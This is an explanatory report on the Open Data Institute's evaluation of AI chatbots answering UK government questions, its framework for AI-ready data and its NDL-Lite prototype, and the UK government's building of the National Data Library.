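Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku when the prompt contained no sample answers. Every model's median was higher than its average, so most answers were good and a minority were very bad. The models almost never declined to answer. In one of the bad answers that the Open Data Institute published, Llama 3.1 8B answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could lead a parent to go to court unnecessarily.

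However, the scoring counts supported claims rather than distinct facts, so an answer that states one correct fact four times would get full marks against a four-fact reference. This flaw may have affected the results for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference did. Its average score is only possible if the judge marked at least 77 per cent of its claims as supported. The average reference is only about 500 characters long, so either many claims relied on the same few facts or the judge was lenient.

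The Open Data Institute concluded that small and open models are good enough for the task, and that government shouldn't lock itself into one supplier. The advice on contracts is sensible regardless, but the ranking behind it is questionable because the open models with the best scores were two Llamas and a Qwen, and the test used a Llama model to judge the answers and a Qwen model to write the reference answers. Open models from other developers did worse. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge possible bias toward the Llama model that served as judge.

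When the researchers added three sample answers to the prompt, six models gave shorter answers. Five of those six scored lower, three of them by only about 0.01. The ODI described this change to the prompt as forcing models to be concise, and reported that it made them less accurate.

Majithia and colleagues left web search to future work, though it greatly changes how a chatbot gets its facts. The government's own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. According to the government blog post *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest tests to 90 per cent, and many of the remaining failures were incomplete answers. The government marks answers differently from the ODI, so their scores aren't comparable. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that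 more than 7,800 people had used the chatbot by its full launch in May.

### Helping people find datasets

A chatbot that looks things up must also find the right source, which is harder for tables than for web pages. Portals match a user's words against metadata, and publishers often write very little of it. Simperl's Bristol slides describe several attempts to improve this.

In one experiment, the researchers had a language model write new descriptions for 255 datasets from the London Datastore, the capital's open data portal, using the existing metadata and sample rows. In test searches, the right dataset came first about 20 per cent more often with these descriptions than with the publishers' own. But another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the queries, and AI-written queries may match AI-written descriptions better than real people's queries would.

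In a test on 252 European datasets, giving the model the column names as well as the title often made its descriptions read worse. Adding sample rows partly restored the descriptions' connection to the data but didn't make them better for human readers.

The team also built OpenDORA, which searches a collection of datasets, reorders the results and uses a language model to write the reply. OpenDORA found more of the relevant datasets than Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 or DeepSeek, and beat the portals' own search tools by 24 to 153 per cent. In a larger benchmark of about 7,000 datasets and 20,000 queries, models without a search step didn't work for real dataset searches.

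Even with search, success depended on good metadata. Search worked best when users asked for a dataset by name. People who ask a question without mentioning data depend most on how well the publisher described the dataset. Simperl calls the problem an open challenge. It will be harder in a national collection, given that the ODI's prototype library, NDL-Lite, holds more than 100,000 datasets (Horton, 2026, *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI*).

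## Advising the UK government and building a test National Data Library

Artificial Lawyer's *ODI Targets GenAI's Lack of Data Transparency* lists five requests that the ODI made to the UK government in a white paper published in July 2024, the month Labour came to power. The ODI wanted broad access to good public and private data, partly because rising prices were shutting out small businesses and universities. It asked the government to enforce data protection and labour rights along the whole data supply chain, which includes the workers who label training data. It wanted people to have more say over how organisations share and use data for AI. It also asked the government to revise the intellectual property regime and increase transparency about the data behind high-risk models.

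The ODI's requests on access and intellectual property can conflict. It wanted the law to protect the creative industries from "unethical AI model training practices", which presumably means giving creators more power to refuse or to charge. But it also worried that nearly 14 per cent of the most popular websites were blocking Common Crawl's crawler, often to protect intellectual property and possibly to sell the material privately. Most universities, unlike large AI companies, can't afford licences and lawyers. The ODI proposed that the government fund well-made datasets, open up more of its own data and look for ways to open up private data. This would help medical researchers, but government data can't easily replace sources such as newspaper archives.

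Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. The Act did not change the copyright rules on AI training, and it created no British equivalent of the EU's requirement that AI developers publish a summary of their training data.

### The library the ODI asked for

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised a National Data Library but gave few details, which left outside organisations plenty of room to suggest what it should be. In August 2024 the Open Data Institute suggested to the government that the library start with good public data, cultural heritage collections and records in trusted research environments. These environments are secure systems where approved researchers analyse sensitive data without taking it away. Many datasets would stay with the bodies that already look after them, and common standards would connect the separate systems. Solid would give people some control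 over their own data. The ODI also warned that it had seen too many data projects fail because they concentrated on making data available and neglected whether anyone would use it.

In January 2025 the entrepreneur Matt Clifford put the library at the centre of the data proposals in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which he wrote for the government. The Open Data Institute welcomed the plan as broadly in line with its own advice, but complained that it left out public oversight, formal standards for data quality and for recording where data came from, and any clear account of the funding. The institute proposed a ten-year roadmap for national data infrastructure to fill these gaps.

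In June 2025, the UK government announced over £100 million for the library. Its progress update, *National Data Library* (2026), describes this as part of £1.9 billion for digital priorities over the spending review period.

### The framework for AI-ready data

In spring 2025 the ODI wrote a framework for deciding whether a dataset is AI-ready. *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) explains its 13 criteria, which are based on earlier research, interviews with five experts and the ODI's experience. The criteria cover the data, the metadata and the surrounding infrastructure, which includes an API (application programming interface) that lets a program request data without a person having to download files.

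One of their test cases was Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned version of an image dataset, which LAION released in 2024 after withdrawing the original. The table gives their ratings.

| Part | Criterion | What the publisher should do | Re-LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Standards | Use the field's shared formats and codes | Met: it uses standard language codes |
| Data | Consistency | Use the same terms and methods throughout | Met: one method produced all the annotations |
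| Data | Identifiable imbalance | Show which groups or sources dominate | Met: users can work this out, though LAION supplies no charts |
| Data | De-identification | Remove or protect personal details | Not met: LAION did not explicitly deal with faces or number plates |
| Data | File format | Supply files that AI software can load easily | Met: the files are in Parquet, a format for large tables |
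| Metadata | Machine-readable format | Describe the dataset in a form software can read | Partly met: it has only a basic, automatic Croissant record |
| Metadata | Attachment to the data | Deliver the description along with the data | Not met: there is no data card or README file |
| Metadata | Technical specifications | Give the size, structure, summary statistics and known gaps | Partly met: details exist for each image but not for the whole dataset |
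| Metadata | Supply chain | Record who collected the data, how, and what has changed | Partly met: LAION explains this elsewhere |
| Metadata | Legal and social information | State the licence and any limits on use | Met: the licence is on the dataset's page |
| Infrastructure | Portal | Let people search for and explore the data | Met: Hugging Face provides this |
| Infrastructure | API | Let programs fetch the data | Met: though the metadata needs a separate request |
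| Infrastructure | Version control | Keep a history of changes | Met: Hugging Face provides this |

Re-LAION-2B met eight criteria, partly met three and failed two, and the researchers judged it not AI-ready because of its metadata. They also tested the record for human insulin in the Protein Data Bank, a long-standing archive of molecular structures. It met only seven criteria and partly met five, with one not applicable, yet they judged it AI-ready. The researchers give no rule for combining the ratings, so both verdicts rest on judgement, though they may be right. The framework is therefore much better for identifying what a publisher needs to fix than for ranking datasets.

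It also has little to do with whether the data is current. A publisher could meet the supply-chain criterion with a dataset that ended in 2018, as long as the metadata gave the date.

In December 2025 the Open Data Institute (ODI) added a fourth part, on governance, to its framework for AI-ready data. The ODI now asks publishers to write their data policies in a form that software can apply, name the people responsible, give a public contact and explain how to get access. It debated whether the framework should also define responsible publishing, but decided to focus mainly on what makes data usable because groups disagree about what responsible governance means. That makes the framework easier to apply, but a dataset could count as AI-ready even if many people would object to its use.

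The Open Data Institute then checked ten well-known open datasets and found that only one, Common Corpus, used a current machine-readable standard such as Croissant. It argued for APIs by citing England's prescribing data, which had 6.3 million API calls in 2023 and 300,000 manual downloads. Those figures show that people use the API, but they exaggerate the difference, because one program can make thousands of calls to get what a person downloads in a single file.

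### NDL-Lite

In March 2026 the ODI published NDL-Lite, a working prototype of the National Data Library, to show that starting the project wasn't difficult. The ODI's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* describes the official project up to then as "mostly abstract".

The prototype holds 38GB of open data, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. The data comes from six public-sector sources, including data.gov.uk and the Office for National Statistics (ONS). In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Simperl counts over 100,000 files. Horton's news report called them datasets, but one dataset can contain many files. In *UK's National Data Library Faces Data Quality Challenges in Early Trial*, Sim reports that processing took four months.

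The Open Data Institute's *NDL Core Data Pipeline*, which appears to be the code behind NDL-Lite, collects the files, cleans them and puts them into a common structure. It then produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Software can compare a question's embedding with those of the datasets, so a search for "car chargers" could find a dataset about electric vehicle infrastructure even if the words don't match. The Open Data Institute also provides an API for searching the collection and downloading text. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can connect to it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to outside data and tools.

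As an example of success, Simperl describes an agent that found and combined official data on electric vehicle charging and transcripts of parliamentary debates. In under a minute, it produced a short report on business opportunities in rural charging. Simperl doesn't say whether anyone checked the report, or whether the agent would have done worse with an ordinary web search.

The ODI had trouble with crime data. A search returned datasets that looked relevant, but many were local authority releases that nobody could combine into a national picture. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not been updated since 2018. A newer version existed, but the ODI couldn't get it through the ONS's API and so couldn't integrate it properly. Horton adds that it was difficult even to follow recorded crimes consistently through to charges or convictions.

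The ONS's economic statistics worked much better. They were clean, standardised, up to date and clearly titled, but they lacked attached metadata, which is one of the two criteria Re-LAION-2B failed outright. Good titles and tidy, current figures seem to have helped more than complete documentation would have, which suggests that publishers with little money should start with those.

When official data was hard to use, agents searched the internet and relied on news articles or commercial databases instead. Simperl treats this as the main warning from the project. The warning is plausible, but neither her article nor the ODI's summary gives the number of trials, the models involved or the share of tasks in which agents went elsewhere. A proper test would give several agents the same questions, first with badly described files and then with cleaned-up versions, and count the sources they used.

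An agent can also be right to go elsewhere. If it needs recent crime figures, it shouldn't rely on a dataset from 2018, and a web search might find the newer official version that the prototype lacked. The harm comes when an agent uses a worse source while a good official one is available, and the published examples don't show how often that happened.

NDL-Lite supports the ODI's claim that a basic library of open data is cheap and quick to build. It doesn't test the harder task of building a library that includes data about individuals, which the ODI's 2024 evidence described as the richest public-sector data. Such a library would need legal permissions, security and a way of deciding who gets access.

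### What the government built

The National Data Library launched publicly in June 2026, a year after the UK government announced its funding. The government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) dates the launch to June 2025, but the government's *Platforms to share and use data* lists only the funding announcement for that month. According to *About the National Data Library*, by the Government Digital Service (GDS), work to turn data.gov.uk, which GDS runs, into the library began in early 2026. Wray, in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*, reported that the public launch came alongside a project on services for young children. Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards (2026), in *Connecting data to enable modern digital government*, date that project to June 2026.

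The library is a redesigned data.gov.uk with collections of popular datasets, a manual for people who manage public data, and the old catalogue, now called the directory. It links to data on other organisations' websites and doesn't hold the data centrally.

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many datasets the library had made available to accredited researchers and commercial developers, and how long access took. In her written answer, the culture minister Stephanie Peacock gave neither figure but said that the team had added over 80 collection pages and that the portal listed over 46,000 other datasets (UK Parliament, *Research*, 2026). Anyone can download most of them immediately, so a waiting time would mean little. A few require a licence from the publisher, and the government doesn't track licensing discussions.

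The team's first priority was fixing broken links, according to *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026). By November 2026 it had removed 60,818 of them and repaired others, cutting the share of links that were broken from over 30 per cent to about 7 per cent. Users had complained about broken links more than anything else. But removing a dead link doesn't restore the data, which had often disappeared because a council or NHS trust had merged or closed, or a hosting company had shut down. The catalogue is now more reliable, but that doesn't mean the government is publishing more or better data.

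The site is much smaller than the library the ODI described in 2024. Its main collections cover business, the environment, government, land, people and transport, with no heading for cultural heritage. Sensitive health records will go through a separate Health Data Research Service, which has up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust and was due to begin delivery by December 2026.

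The more ambitious work is in "kickstarter" projects, five of which the government announced in January 2026. One explores whether connecting records on earnings, benefits and energy use could identify households that need help with their bills. Another looks at making the National Archives' legal data AI-ready, so that small businesses could get cheap legal guidance. All five were experiments at that point, and the government described only what they would explore.

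An expert advisory group set up in September 2025 closed a year later, and responsibility for the library passed from DSIT to the Government Chief Data Officer in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Members had joined for 12 months, so the group's closure alone isn't evidence of a problem.

### Public concerns

Before most of this work began, DSIT commissioned research on public opinion. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) covers ten online focus groups and ten interviews held in February and March 2025. That is enough to identify people's worries, but not to estimate how common each one is.

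The word "library" made participants think of a central store of data that the public could walk into. Researchers explained that the National Data Library would instead help people get access to data held elsewhere. This reassured some participants, but they often returned to their first idea. Many also suspected that the government had purposes it wasn't disclosing.

Participants wanted to know who could access which data and why, especially if the users were outside the public sector. They thought the data should be used in the public interest, preferred it to be anonymised or aggregated, and wanted some influence over how the library works, including the ability to opt in or out.

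These worries matter far more for the kickstarters, which may connect records about individual households, than for a catalogue of open data, where few of them apply. The ODI asked in 2024 for people to have more say, and complained in 2025 that the Action Plan lacked detail on how users would shape the library. The Ipsos findings support the ODI on both points. A project that links benefits and energy records could meet every technical criterion for AI-ready data and still lose public support if nobody can find out who used the records.

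### How much influence the ODI had

The clearest evidence of the ODI's influence is the UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026), which repeat the ODI's definition of AI-ready data and set out four pillars "based on the ODI's framework". The ODI supplied the basic structure of official advice to the whole public sector. The government also interviewed public bodies and added a good deal of its own material, including advice on storing data at several levels of detail and preparing embeddings. DSIT produced the guidelines and already had a relationship with the ODI, having funded some of its work. The action plan in the guidelines consists of suggestions, which departments may not follow.

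The ODI's effect on the library is much harder to isolate because several groups wanted similar things. The January 2026 progress update names the ODI among the organisations whose reports the government considered, alongside Public Digital, the Startup Coalition, the Tony Blair Institute and the Wellcome Trust. The Bennett Institute's *What the National Data Library should look like* (2025) proposes a central hub joining small components that each do one job, which resembles the ODI's decentralised design. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Johnson and Refsum, 2025), a report for the Tony Blair Institute and The Entrepreneurs Network, also argues that Britain's data infrastructure is fragmented and out of date. The ODI has noted that this report cites its work, so some of its influence may have been indirect.

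The government lists the advisory group's 11 members, who include the heads of the Bennett Institute and the Startup Coalition. It does not list a role at the ODI for any of them.

The NDL-Lite prototype appeared in March 2026, after the government had published its guidelines and begun remaking data.gov.uk, so it cannot explain the main decisions. Simperl acknowledged at the time that the data.gov.uk team was already cleaning and organising its data. The prototype may have affected later priorities, but Lanman and Panayotova attribute the focus on broken links to feedback and research on the site's users.

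In its August 2024 evidence, the ODI overstated its role by saying it was "instrumental in launching data.gov.uk". The site opened in 2010, two years before the ODI existed. The credit belongs to Berners-Lee, who co-founded the site and later set up the ODI, and to his colleagues at the time.
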